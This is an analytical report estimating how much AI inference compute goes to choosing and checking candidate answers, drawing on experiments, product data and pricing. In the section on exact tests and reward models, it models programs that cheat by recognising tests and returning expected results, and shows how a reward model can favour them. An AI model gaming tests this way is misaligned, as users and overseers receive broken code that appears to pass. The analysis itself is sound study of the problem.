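| Candidates | Generating them | Scoring with the reward model | Two checks each by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 552 seconds |
| 4 | 288 seconds | 0.21 seconds | 657 seconds |
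| 8 | 448 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 993 seconds |
| 32 | 1,434 seconds | 1.66 seconds | 3,424 seconds |
| 128 | 5,514 seconds | 6.65 seconds | 13,161 seconds |

Generating four candidates took only 6% longer than generating one, which is the effect Erdil derived for small batches. With 32 candidates and the reward model, m was 5.3 in chip time but 32.6 in operations. However, the chip had no other requests to serve. A busy provider would fill the batch with other customers' requests, so extra candidates would displace those requests and m in chip time would be much closer to 32.6.

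### More candidates or more checking

With a fixed budget, compute used for checking can't go to generating more candidates. Singhi and colleagues tested which use is better for mathematics and science problems by comparing voting with a judge model that scored each solution.

With equal numbers of solutions, the judge looked efficient. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, it needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting for the same accuracy. But this ignored the 32 checks per solution. When the team counted them, the judge needed up to eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. The pattern held for other models and problems:

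| Generator | Problems | Compute to match voting | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | GPQA | – | 256 times | 2.5% |
| QwQ, 32 billion (a reasoning model) | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

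The judge helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it almost doubled the success rate of voting with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but this took 256 times as much compute.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget C between generating solutions and checking them with a judge. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, a service should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. Since v is proportional to the number of checks per solution, it also rises about 2.5-fold. If the developer divides compute efficiently, we should therefore expect v to be higher in a high-compute mode for hard problems than in a low-compute one.

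These results may not apply to ordinary conversation, where any two answers are unlikely to match, so voting is impossible. To choose among candidate answers in conversation, a service has to use a reward model or a judge.

Combining a reward model with voting can improve accuracy over voting alone for little extra compute. In Montgomery and colleagues' experiment on AIME 2025, single answers were correct 51.9% of the time. Choosing the solution with the highest reward-model score out of 32 raised this to 60.8%, and voting raised it to 66.6%. The best method averaged the scores of all the solutions that reached the same answer and penalized answers that few solutions reached. It was correct 69.1% of the time and used 2% more compute than voting. Choosing the highest-scoring solution probably did worse because a single wrong solution with a high score could win.

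Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates. On AIME 2024, going from one candidate to four raised accuracy from 66.8% to 79.7% with the combined methods. Going from four to 32 candidates added only about six more points, while m rose from about 4 to 33. A company that pays for its own chips would have good reason to stop at a small N.

Newer methods reduce compute further by checking less. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), a low-compute reward model ranks the candidates, and a high-compute verifier then checks only those likely enough to pass to justify the compute. If the reward model has a v of 0.02, the verifier has a v of 1.55, and the verifier checks two of eight candidates, the average v is 0.02 + 0.25 × 1.55, or 0.41, and m falls from 20.4 to 11.3. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports that placing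 checks more carefully raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 45.0% to 51.8% while reducing verifier calls from 64 to 54.

Services can also stop generating candidates early. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier that considers all the candidates together when it scores each one. Its scores were reliable enough that generation could stop early and still match the accuracy of other methods in less than half the time. With such a system, the N in a product's settings would be a maximum, and the average could be much lower.

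The compute used by a check can be hard to measure even with full access to the system. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) studies a system that checks proofs step by step and declines to answer when it can't certify a result. The paper compares this system with voting on the same token budget. That budget is enough for about 8 sampled answers if only output tokens are counted, or 19 if input tokens are also counted. The counts differ because checking uses many input tokens. According to the paper, neither count is equivalent to operations or money, because the system uses several models. On GPQA, the comparison with voting was inconclusive when both methods answered the same proportion of questions.

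*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, recommends having the verifier answer the question itself wherever choosing among candidates does no better than the verifier's own answer. This also takes less compute, since the verifier doesn't have to read any candidates. In the study, selection was worthwhile only when voting still left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the generator and came from a different model family. A provider normally serves only its own models, so this combination may be more common among customers, who can buy from several companies.

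Software is a more promising case for selection because tests can show whether a program works. *SWE-World* (2026) tested selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. A 32-billion-parameter agent solved 55.0% of them in one attempt and 68.2% when a verifier chose among eight attempts. Two older verifiers, also choosing among eight, reached only about 59.5%. The better verifier is also a 32-billion-parameter model, which writes a prediction of the test results instead of running the tests. This avoids setting up the software for each problem, but it replaces a check that uses almost no model compute with one that uses a large model.

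In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Qwen3-32B made 16 attempts at each software problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a checklist for each problem, and GPT-5 used it to judge the attempts. Choosing an attempt this way solved 40.6% of the problems, compared with 33.6% when choosing with tests that an agent wrote. Before using this design in a product, a company would want to know whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write better programs itself for less money.

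### OpenRouter's benchmark of Fusion

OpenRouter's Fusion merges answers instead of selecting one, but its benchmark results are a rare test of a panel that customers can buy. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas reports results on 100 research tasks from DRACO, a benchmark by the search company Perplexity. OpenRouter sells Fusion, so it had an interest in a good result.

| Configuration | Score |
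|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, merged by Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, merged by Opus 4.8 | 68.3% |
| Two answers from Opus 4.8, merged by Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Three cheaper models, merged by Opus 4.8 | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone (the best of the three cheaper models) | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |

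The two configurations with Fable 5 cover only 93 tasks, because the model's content filters blocked the other seven.

The most informative comparison is between Opus 4.8 alone and two Opus 4.8 answers merged by the same model. The merged answers scored 6.7 points higher, with no other model contributing. Thomas attributes a meaningful part of Fusion's benefit to the merging step. But the test doesn't include a judge that only picks the better of the two answers, so we can't tell how much merging adds beyond selection.

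Extra searching could also explain some of the gain. Thomas suggests that Opus 4.8 alone might have scored higher with a higher limit on tool calls. If the limit applied to each model separately, two copies of Opus 4.8 could do twice as many searches as one. A fair test would allow the single model as many tool calls as the whole panel.

The post doesn't give token counts, so we can't calculate m from it. Thomas says that Fusion often takes two to three times as long as a standard call, but the panel members run in parallel, so the difference in time understates the extra compute. The panel of cheaper models cost half as much as Fable 5 and came within one point of its score. With that panel, a customer could pay less by replacing one expensive answer with several cheap ones, even though most of the panel's compute would go to extra answers and comparison.

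Thomas used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to grade the answers. DRACO has about 39 criteria for each task, and the grader applied each one three times, making about 117 judgments per answer. These judgments did not affect what the panel wrote.

### Where coding agents' tokens go

Coding agents write, test and revise programs over many steps, and their logs show how many tokens each step takes. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30 small software projects built by ChatDev, a system in which several copies of a model, in this case GPT-5, play roles such as programmer and reviewer.

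The published shares add up to 128% because each is an average over only the projects in which that stage occurred. The last column below gives averages over all 30 projects, counting a missing stage as zero.

| Stage | Projects | Average share when it occurred | Average share over all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 30 | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| Documentation | 30 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| First draft of the code | 30 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
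| Completing unfinished code | 6 | 26.8% | 5.4% |
| Testing | 12 | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Design | 30 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

(The paper gives project counts only for testing and completing code. The others are assumed to be 30, which makes the last column add up to 100%.)

Salim and colleagues conclude that refinement and verification are the main cost of this kind of software development. But their "code review" stage includes both the reviewer's comments and the programmer's changes, so 59.4% is far too high an estimate for verification alone. The model generated nearly half of the tokens in this stage, counting its reasoning.

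It is also unclear whether any of this counts as selection, because ChatDev revises one program instead of choosing among several. The selection share is zero if we count none of the revised versions as candidates, and it could approach 64% if we count every version that the system reviews or tests. The opening section's rule counts only complete versions that an agent tests, which would give a much lower figure than 64% because testing was rare.

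Agents that work alone have a different pattern. *LoLBench* (2026) measured 28 coding agents on long tasks in large software systems. Finding the relevant code used the most tokens. Verification took 26.4% of uncached input tokens, and editing took 19.8%. During repairs, verification's share rose to 36.6%. These agents read about 11 times as many uncached tokens as they generated, so input is a large part of their compute. Much of the verification consists of reading test results and code, so v for such an agent could be well above zero even though running the tests uses no model compute.

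More reasoning effort doesn't seem to lead to many more tests. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at low and very high effort. The agent took 23 more actions per task at the higher setting, and more than half of these were exploring and reading. File edits rose from about five to about eight. Test runs rose only from 4.7 to 5.4, which could be due to chance. If each test run checked a new complete version, N would be about five at either setting. The true number is probably lower, since agents also rerun tests and test parts of a program.

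Having another model review the work takes much less compute than starting again. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents, using seven models. Without added checks, only 6–14% of the turns in which agents edited code were followed by a recognized check before the next edit.

The most efficient designs used a separate critic, which examined the finished work and returned its findings for the agent to fix:

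| Added check | Terminal-Bench: cost | Terminal-Bench: gain | SWE-bench Verified: cost | SWE-bench Verified: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critic | 1.13–1.25 times | 5.9–9.5 points | 1.00–1.04 times | 3.9–6.6 points |
| Rejecting the agent's first claim to be finished | 1.60–1.76 times | 2.1–6.0 points | 1.48–1.56 times | 4.1–6.2 points |

(Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. Costs are in dollars and include the revisions.)

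The critic gained about five points on SWE-bench Verified and added at most 4% to the cost. In *SWE-World*, choosing among eight attempts gained 13.2 points but took more than eight times the compute. The two results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and Zhang and colleagues tested only some of the problems. Still, the critic is so much cheaper that a developer would probably try one before paying for several complete attempts.

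When developers run several attempts, they could greatly increase total compute. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that an agent working on a SWE-bench Verified problem used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Three extra attempts at one such problem would use as many tokens as about 3,600 conversations. Most of these tokens are resent input, which is often cached, so the difference in compute is smaller.

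Bai and colleagues also ran each agent four times on every problem. On average, the longest run used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, but using more tokens didn't reliably produce a better result. Accuracy rose slightly from the shortest run to the next and then levelled off. In the longer runs, the agents went back to the same files more often to view and edit them. A service that delivered the longest attempt would therefore be a poor substitute for one that used a verifier.

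### Judges and panels in use

To learn how many companies use these designs, we need evidence from working products rather than laboratory results. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. They focused on 86 systems in use or in pilot tests.

Among the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the work and 52% used a judge model. The question covered evaluation in general, including judges that score answers after delivery, so the 52% doesn't measure how many agents use candidate selection. With only 31 responses, sampling error alone gives a range of about 35–68% for judge models. Pan and colleagues advise against treating such figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is, partly because many respondents came from the researchers'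 own professional networks.

In the interviews, every team that used a judge model combined it with human review. The judge scored the agent's confidence in each answer, and the system sent low-confidence answers to an expert. The team also checked a random sample of the high-confidence answers. This process checks answers but doesn't choose between candidates. If the expert asked the agent to try again and then chose between the answers, only the extra answer would use inference compute, because a person would make the choice.

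Other findings in the survey do not necessarily indicate selection. For example, 59% of the systems used more than one model, but the teams interviewed did this to send simple tasks to cheaper models, to handle speech, or to keep an old model running when a new one broke their software. None of these uses requires two models to answer the same question.

Many of these teams probably had the time and money to generate several answers and choose among them. Two-thirds of respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer, and interviewed teams described the cost of running models as negligible compared with the cost of the experts they were helping. But they preferred simple systems they could control, and 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Two of the coding teams could check programs by compiling them and running tests, which makes it practical to retry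 until the tests pass. For most other agents, there was no quick way to tell whether an answer was right.

The interviews and survey took place between April and November 2025, before the newer methods in this section and products such as Fusion appeared. Companies may use selection more now that it is easier to buy. But OpenRouter advises programmers to use Fusion sparingly. Thomas recommends letting an ordinary model do routine coding and call the panel only for questions worth more time and money, such as how to structure a large program.

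Companies that run panels themselves can measure how many tokens the panels use. vLLM's version of Fusion can report the total tokens used by the panel, the judge and the final answer, along with each panel member's output. Dividing that total by the tokens for one ordinary answer would give a rough value of m. Individual programmers have some of the same information. According to *TraceLab* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by default save a log of every session, including the tokens used by each model call. The reasoning in these logs is encrypted, but a programmer who asked for three versions of a program and kept one could still add up the tokens used for the other two.

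## A combined estimate and what it implies for behaviour

Experiments give reasonable values for the compute multiple m, because researchers can count the candidates and measure the verifier's compute. The affected-request share p is harder to estimate, and the selection share depends heavily on it. The table below applies the formula from the opening section to three scenarios. The last column assumes affected requests are hard questions that would take ten times as much compute as other requests even without selection.

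| p | m | S if affected requests are ordinary | S if they are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 10 | 8.3% | 45% |
| 5% | 10 | 31% | 76% |

The size of the affected requests matters about as much as their number, so the estimate needs a version of p that weights requests by compute. Let w be the compute that an affected request would take without selection, divided by what other requests take. If no request used selection, the affected requests would take this fraction of all inference compute:

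q = pw / (1 − p + pw)

Using q in place of p makes the formula for S correct for requests of any size. If a service has several kinds of selection, their contributions add up:

X = q₁(m₁ − 1) + q₂(m₂ − 1) + ...

S = X / (1 + X)

### Pro mode in ChatGPT

ChatGPT stands in here for all consumer chat services. More than 100 million of its over 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Most of them don't have pro mode in ordinary chat, a feature OpenAI offers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans.

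OpenAI forecast early in 2026 that its Pro subscribers would double during the year but still make up less than 1% of all subscribers. *OpenAI prévoit une chute de 80% du nombre d'abonnements à ChatGPT Plus* (2026) quotes this from The Information. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI targets 122Mn ChatGPT subscribers by 2026 with new $8 plan push* (2026) gives the forecast total as about 122 million. December's figure, which includes business customers, is lower, at just over 100 million, and 1% of that is about a million people.

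Older card data give a similar proportion. Search Engine Land put Pro at 5.8% of ChatGPT's consumer sales in January 2025, when it cost ten times as much as Plus, so about 0.6% of subscribers had it. But the number of Pro subscribers may have risen faster than OpenAI expected, because the company later introduced a $100 Pro plan that includes the Pro model, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yeni 100 dolarlık ChatGPT Pro aboneliğini duyurdu!*

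Business customers are probably the larger group with access. In February 2026 OpenAI had 50 million paying subscribers and over 9 million paid business accounts, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). If that proportion has held, about 15 million of December's 100 million paying users are business users.

Most people with access to a slow mode don't use it on a given day. Before GPT-5 introduced automatic routing, people had to choose a reasoning model by hand, and only 7% of Plus subscribers and under 1% of free users did so each day. Routing raised these figures to 24% and 7%, according to Sam Altman, quoted in Willison (2025). The figures count anyone who used a reasoning model that day, so the share of messages may have been lower. The service has also changed since then. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows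 why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said that the router reduced daily use because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Pro mode is slower than ordinary reasoning, and people have to choose it by hand.

| Input | Central value | High value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Sourced |
| Pro subscribers | 1 million | 3 million | Central inferred, high assumed |
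| Business users with access | 15 million | 15 million | Inferred |
| Messages per person, compared with the average user | 5 times | 5 times | Assumed |
| Share of Pro subscribers' messages in pro mode | 10% | 30% | Assumed |
| Share of business users' messages in pro mode | 1% | 5% | Assumed |
| Size of these requests without selection, w | 10 | 10 | Partly inferred from prices |

The value of w comes from the price of GPT-6 Pro, whose tokens cost five times as much as GPT-6's, and an assumption that people ask it questions that need answers twice as long. With the central values, pro mode handles 0.10% of messages and q is 1.0%. With the high values, it handles 0.69% and q is 6.5%.

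OpenRouter's description of pro mode's cost suggests a multiple between three and eight, but we don't know how much of the extra work is selection. In the central case, we therefore assume a fivefold cost and count half of the four extra units as selection, so m is 3. In the high case, we assume a multiple of eight and count all the extra work as selection. In the low case, we count none of it.

### Selection through the API

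For pro models sold through the API, we can use OpenRouter's traffic, where GPT-5.5 Pro had about 0.6% of its family's tokens. Its share of the family's compute was 3.4% if its higher price covers tokens that OpenAI didn't report. Treating the whole API market like this family probably overstates the share, because many popular models have no pro version. After removing the extra work from the pro model's share, q is about 0.1% in the first case and 0.6% in the second.

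Selection that customers run themselves is harder to estimate. The experiments suggest a small N, since most of the improvement in Montgomery and colleagues' tests came from the first four candidates. A test suite or small reward model adds little compute, so a central m of 4 is reasonable. There is no comparable evidence for q, and its central value of 2% is a guess based mainly on Pan and colleagues' interviews, in which teams preferred simple systems. The high case is best-of-5 on a tenth of all work, which would look the same as ordinary traffic in OpenRouter's published rankings.

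Coding agents need a separate line in the estimate because they often test and replace complete versions of a program without starting the task again. The versions share all the earlier reading and planning, so m can be close to 1. Suppose an agent uses 100 units of compute on a task, including ten to write and test versions that it later replaces. Without those versions the task would have taken 90 units, so m is 100/90, or about 1.1. Even a multiple this small matters if agents use a large fraction of API compute. At 30%, they would contribute 0.03 to X, half as much as customers who run best-of-4 on 2% of their work.

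### The combined estimate

Each cell in the first six rows below gives q and then m. The low case assumes that providers never select among candidates, that coding agents repair programs without replacing complete versions, and that customers use selection only occasionally.

| Traffic | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, standard requests | 0 | 0 | 5%, 2 | Assumed |
| Chat, pro mode | 0 | 1.0%, 3 | 6.5%, 8 | Inferred from subscriptions, with assumed use |
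| API, standard requests | 0 | 0 | 5%, 2 | Assumed |
| API, pro models | 0 | 0.1%, 3 | 0.6%, 6 | Inferred from OpenRouter and prices |
| API, customers choosing among fresh attempts | 0.5%, 2 | 2%, 4 | 10%, 5 | q assumed, m inferred |
| API, coding agents replacing complete versions | 0 | 30%, 1.1 | 50%, 1.3 | Assumed |
| **Selection share, chat** | **0%** | **2%** | **34%** | |
| **Selection share, API** | **0.5%** | **8%** | **39%** | |
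| Output checks, as a share of generation and checking | 1% | 10% | 20% | Ends sourced, middle assumed |

Combining chat and API traffic requires knowing how providers' inference compute divides between them. The API accounted for about 26% of Google's tokens in May 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, received about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by use in 2025 and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so usage-based sales made up 83% of the two combined. Tokens and revenue don't measure compute directly, but they give a range of mixes. The central selection share is about 4% with Google's mix and about 7% with Anthropic's.

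A reasonable central estimate is therefore that choosing and checking candidate answers takes about 5% of inference compute across the whole market, with a range from a few tenths of a percent to a little over a third. We got the ends of the range by setting nearly every uncertain input low or high together, so it isn't a statistical confidence interval. So many inputs are unlikely to be low or high at once, but some could also be outside the ranges we assumed.

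Output checks are listed separately because they aren't selection, and they could easily take more compute than selection does. If they add 20% to all other compute, including them in the total lowers a selection share of 5% to about 4%.

Changing one API input at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Change to the central API case | Selection share |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Customers use fresh attempts for 0.5% of work instead of 2% | 4% |
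| Customers use fresh attempts for 10% of work | 25% |
| Customers use a judge that reasons at length, so m is 10.2 instead of 4 | 18% |
| Coding agents have m of 1.3 instead of 1.1 | 13% |
| Pro models are at their high values | 11% |

The estimate depends most on how often customers run selection, which is also the input with the least evidence. In chat, the equivalent unknown is how often people with pro mode use it. If they used it ten times as often as the central case assumes, selection's share of chat compute would rise from 2% to 16%.

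### What the evidence excludes

Pro mode almost certainly doesn't handle 5% of ChatGPT messages. About 1.3% of weekly users have access to it. Even if each of them sends five times as many messages as the average user, three-quarters of their messages would have to use pro mode to reach 5%. That seems implausible for a slow mode with message limits, given how few people chose reasoning models manually.

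OpenRouter's data similarly exclude heavy use of pro models and ready-made panels among its own customers. Outside OpenRouter, they are only suggestive.

The published evidence does not rule out a large selection share from unannounced selection in ordinary answers. If a provider generated two candidates for every message and kept one, its selection share would be 50%, which would be consistent with the token totals and computing costs in the earlier sections. The main reason to doubt this is that a provider short of compute could serve roughly twice as many requests by generating one answer to each. A provider might still decide that better answers were worth the extra compute for some requests, so the high case includes best-of-2 on 5% of standard traffic.

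The share of deployed inference compute that goes to choosing and checking candidate answers is quite possibly below 1%, but it could be exactly zero only if no customer ever retried a program until its tests passed.

### From a share to the number of requests

If a provider did publish its selection share, readers would want to know how many answers selection affects. Rearranging the formula gives

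p = S / [(1 − S)(m − 1)]

| Selection share | p if m = 2 | p if m = 4 | p if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 25% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% | 11% |

A selection share of 20% could thus mean that one answer in four went through selection, or only about one in 36. These figures assume that, without selection, the affected requests would use as much compute as other requests. If they would use ten times as much, a 20% share with m = 10 would mean that only 0.3% of requests went through selection.

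Under the central estimate, most people rarely receive an answer chosen from several candidates. In the chat case, about one message in a thousand gets such an answer, and nearly all of those messages come from people who chose pro mode. But a programmer whose agent makes several attempts at each task could receive one every day.

### Why compute doesn't measure selection strength

Besides the number of affected requests, we need to know how much selection changes the answers. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, we divide each answer's probability with selection by its probability without selection, take the natural logarithm of the ratio, and average these logarithms over the answers that selection delivers. The result is in nats. If selection makes every answer it delivers four times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

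For best-of-N, we can calculate the divergence by giving each possible answer a position u between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that an answer at 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the model's ordinary answers. A single ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With N candidates, selection multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by N × u^(N−1), since the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower. The logarithm of this factor is ln N + (N − 1) ln u. Among winning answers, ln u averages −1/N, so the divergence is

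ln N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence, although many researchers have used it as the exact value. The formula can overstate the divergence because the calculation above treats u as continuous, whereas a language model has a finite set of possible answers and can produce the same one twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the true divergence is within 2N(N − 1)δ of the formula. For a page of prose, δ is tiny, so the formula is nearly exact unless N is very large. For a chess move or a yes-or-no answer, the true value can be much lower.

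The table is based on the assumption that scoring takes almost no compute. The fourth column gives the highest possible chance that the winner scores higher than a fresh ordinary answer. Beirami and colleagues show that this maximum is N/(N + 1).

| N | Candidates discarded | Largest shift, in nats | Chance of beating a fresh answer, at most | S if 1% of requests use selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
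| 2 | 50% | 0.19 | 67% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.64 | 80% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.40 | 91% | 8.3% |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 98% | 39% |
| 512 | 99.8% | 5.24 | 99.8% | 84% |

Going from 4 to 64 candidates takes 16 times as much compute but increases the largest possible shift only fivefold. The fraction of candidates the service discards is an even worse guide to the shift, because it rises only from 75% to 98%.

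The largest possible shift, averaged over all requests, also differs between uses of selection that take the same 9.1% share of compute. It is 0.019 nats for best-of-2 on 10% of requests, 0.015 for best-of-11 on 1% and 0.004 for best-of-101 on 0.1%. Light selection on many requests can therefore have the most effect overall, although the people who receive heavily selected answers can be affected more.

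### Exact tests and reward models

The choice of verifier matters even when N is the same. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The shift never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates the service draws, because selection can at most make the good output certain.

The same reasoning applies to a test suite. Suppose a fraction a of programs pass, and the service delivers a random passing program, or a random failure if none pass. As N grows, the shift approaches ln(1/a). If a quarter of programs pass, the shift is 0.41 nats with 4 candidates and 1.39 with 64. A reward model that gives every program a different score would produce shifts of up to 0.64 and 3.17 nats for the same numbers of candidates. It also ranks the passing programs against each other, which is useful only if the score reflects real differences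 in quality.

KL divergence doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. Choosing answers with a perfect test never makes them less accurate, however many candidates the service draws. But in the experiment by Yu and colleagues from the opening section, choosing answers with a reward model eventually reduced accuracy as N grew.

Real test suites are imperfect, but their errors can grow less with N than a reward model's. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct, 1% cheat by recognizing the tests and returning the expected results, and the rest fail. The table compares a test suite that passes both the correct and cheating programs with a reward model that scores the cheating programs highest.

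| Chance that the user receives a cheating program | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite, random choice among programs that pass | 1% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Reward model that scores cheating highest | 1% | 3.9% | 47% |

The two services could spend almost the same share of their inference compute on selection yet have very different chances of returning a cheating program. With the test suite, that chance can't rise above 1 in 21, the proportion of cheats among passing programs. The reward model will select a cheating program if there is even one among the candidates, and a set of 64 has a 47% chance of including at least one.

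### Rewards in training

The selection share is a poor measure of how far reward models influence deployed behaviour, because developers also use rewards in training. That training affects every answer a model gives, including those a service generates once and sends without checking. Its effect could be much larger than that of selection.

Training and selection push the model's answers in similar directions. Beirami and colleagues describe a common training objective, which is to maximize expected reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. Lowering β lets the reward change the model more, much as raising N does in best-of-N.

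Developers can also train a model directly on the selected answers. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-N answers to fine-tune Llama 2, and that several research groups have since tried to train models to imitate best-of-N without the extra sampling. Ord calls this step distillation and describes a cycle in which the developer improves a model's answers with extra inference compute, trains a new model to produce answers of that quality without it, and starts again from the new model.

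Two hypothetical providers have the same original model and reward model. One runs best-of-64 on 1% of requests, so its selection share is 39% and the average shift over all requests is at most 0.03 nats. The other trains its model to imitate best-of-64 and then generates one answer per request. If the imitation is perfect, its selection share is zero, but the shift can be up to 3.17 nats on every request. A reward model can therefore influence a provider's answers even when the selection share is zero.

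Training can also make an answer more likely than a single round of selection can. Best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as likely, so if a model gives an answer once in a million attempts, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million. Three rounds of perfect distillation from best-of-64 could make it up to 262,144 times as likely, and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) has no such built-in limit. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, so rewards may have considerable influence on current models.

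The selection share is still useful for the narrower purpose of judging how well tests of single answers from a released model represent what people receive. These tests capture the effects of training rewards but miss any selection that a service adds afterwards. A company can also replace a verifier overnight without changing the model, and a verifier can use information that training couldn't have included, such as the test suite for a customer's own program. A low selection share would suggest that tests of single answers cover most of what people receive, but not that reward models have little influence on those answers.

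A change in the share over time is harder to interpret. If OpenAI trained its next model to match its current pro mode's answers, customers might stop paying for the slower mode. The selection share would then fall, even though the verifier's selection criteria would now affect every answer.

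## Why the share is not published and how it could be tracked

No company appears to have explained why it doesn't publish its selection share. Some have given reasons for withholding related information, such as a model's hidden reasoning or the compute it uses to answer requests. Outsiders have to infer any other reasons from companies' incentives.

### Reasons companies have stated

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1-preview, an early reasoning model whose raw chain of thought OpenAI decided not to show users. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's reasons, which included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Willison takes "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train models on the reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from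 Asimov's Addendum, gives a similar explanation, which is also an outsider's interpretation.

The concern about imitation applies much more to the candidates and their scores than to the selection share. A rival could train a reward model on records of ten candidates with a verifier's score for each, but a figure such as 5% of inference compute going to selection would provide no training data.

Microsoft has objected to reporting inference compute itself. In 2025, while the European Union was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI, the company set out its objections in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It listed "compute consumption in the inference stage" among the items that went beyond the EU's AI Act and implicated trade secrets "without clear value for regulatory outcomes". In the detailed part of the comments, however, Microsoft argued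 only that the Act concerns compute used to develop a model. It didn't explain what a rival could learn from the inference figure. (According to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the comments to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025.)

Companies sometimes withhold information for more mundane reasons. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 developers to report on their practices, and only seven did. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy.

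### Reasons inferred from incentives

A provider may worry that disclosing compute figures could let customers and rivals work out its margins. If OpenAI had disclosed how much compute a GPT-5.5 Pro request took, readers could have compared it with the sixfold price and estimated the markup. But they could learn much less from a company-wide share, because it combines many products with different prices.

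Rivals could also copy a provider's methods. If a company reported that it generates four candidates for hard coding questions and ranks them with a small reward model, rivals would learn which design it had found worthwhile. The advantage would probably be modest, since researchers have already published experiments with similar designs. The reward model's training data would be more useful to a rival, but a company can report its selection share without revealing that data.

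Another likely reason companies don't publish the share is that there is no standard for what to count. The imaginary provider in the opening section could report 0.9%, 9.1% or 10%, depending on what it counted. A company that reported 10% might seem to use far more selection than a rival that reported 0.9%, even if the two ran identical services. Companies filling in the EU code's documentation form have to describe their own methods for measuring training energy and inference compute, unless the EU adopts measurement rules. If even these quantities lack a standard method, companies are unlikely to have agreed on one for selection.

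Companies are also under little pressure to publish this share because hardly anyone asks for it. None of the 100 indicators in Wan and colleagues' index covers sampling several answers or verifying them. The closest is "benchmarked inference", the compute and time a model needs for a specified task on specified hardware. Only IBM and Writer, two of the 13 companies in the index, disclosed it. Companies earned an average of 25% of the points for usage data, and none gave detailed statistics on its flagship model's use. Google received no points for usage data although it announces monthly token totals, presumably because it doesn't break them down by model.

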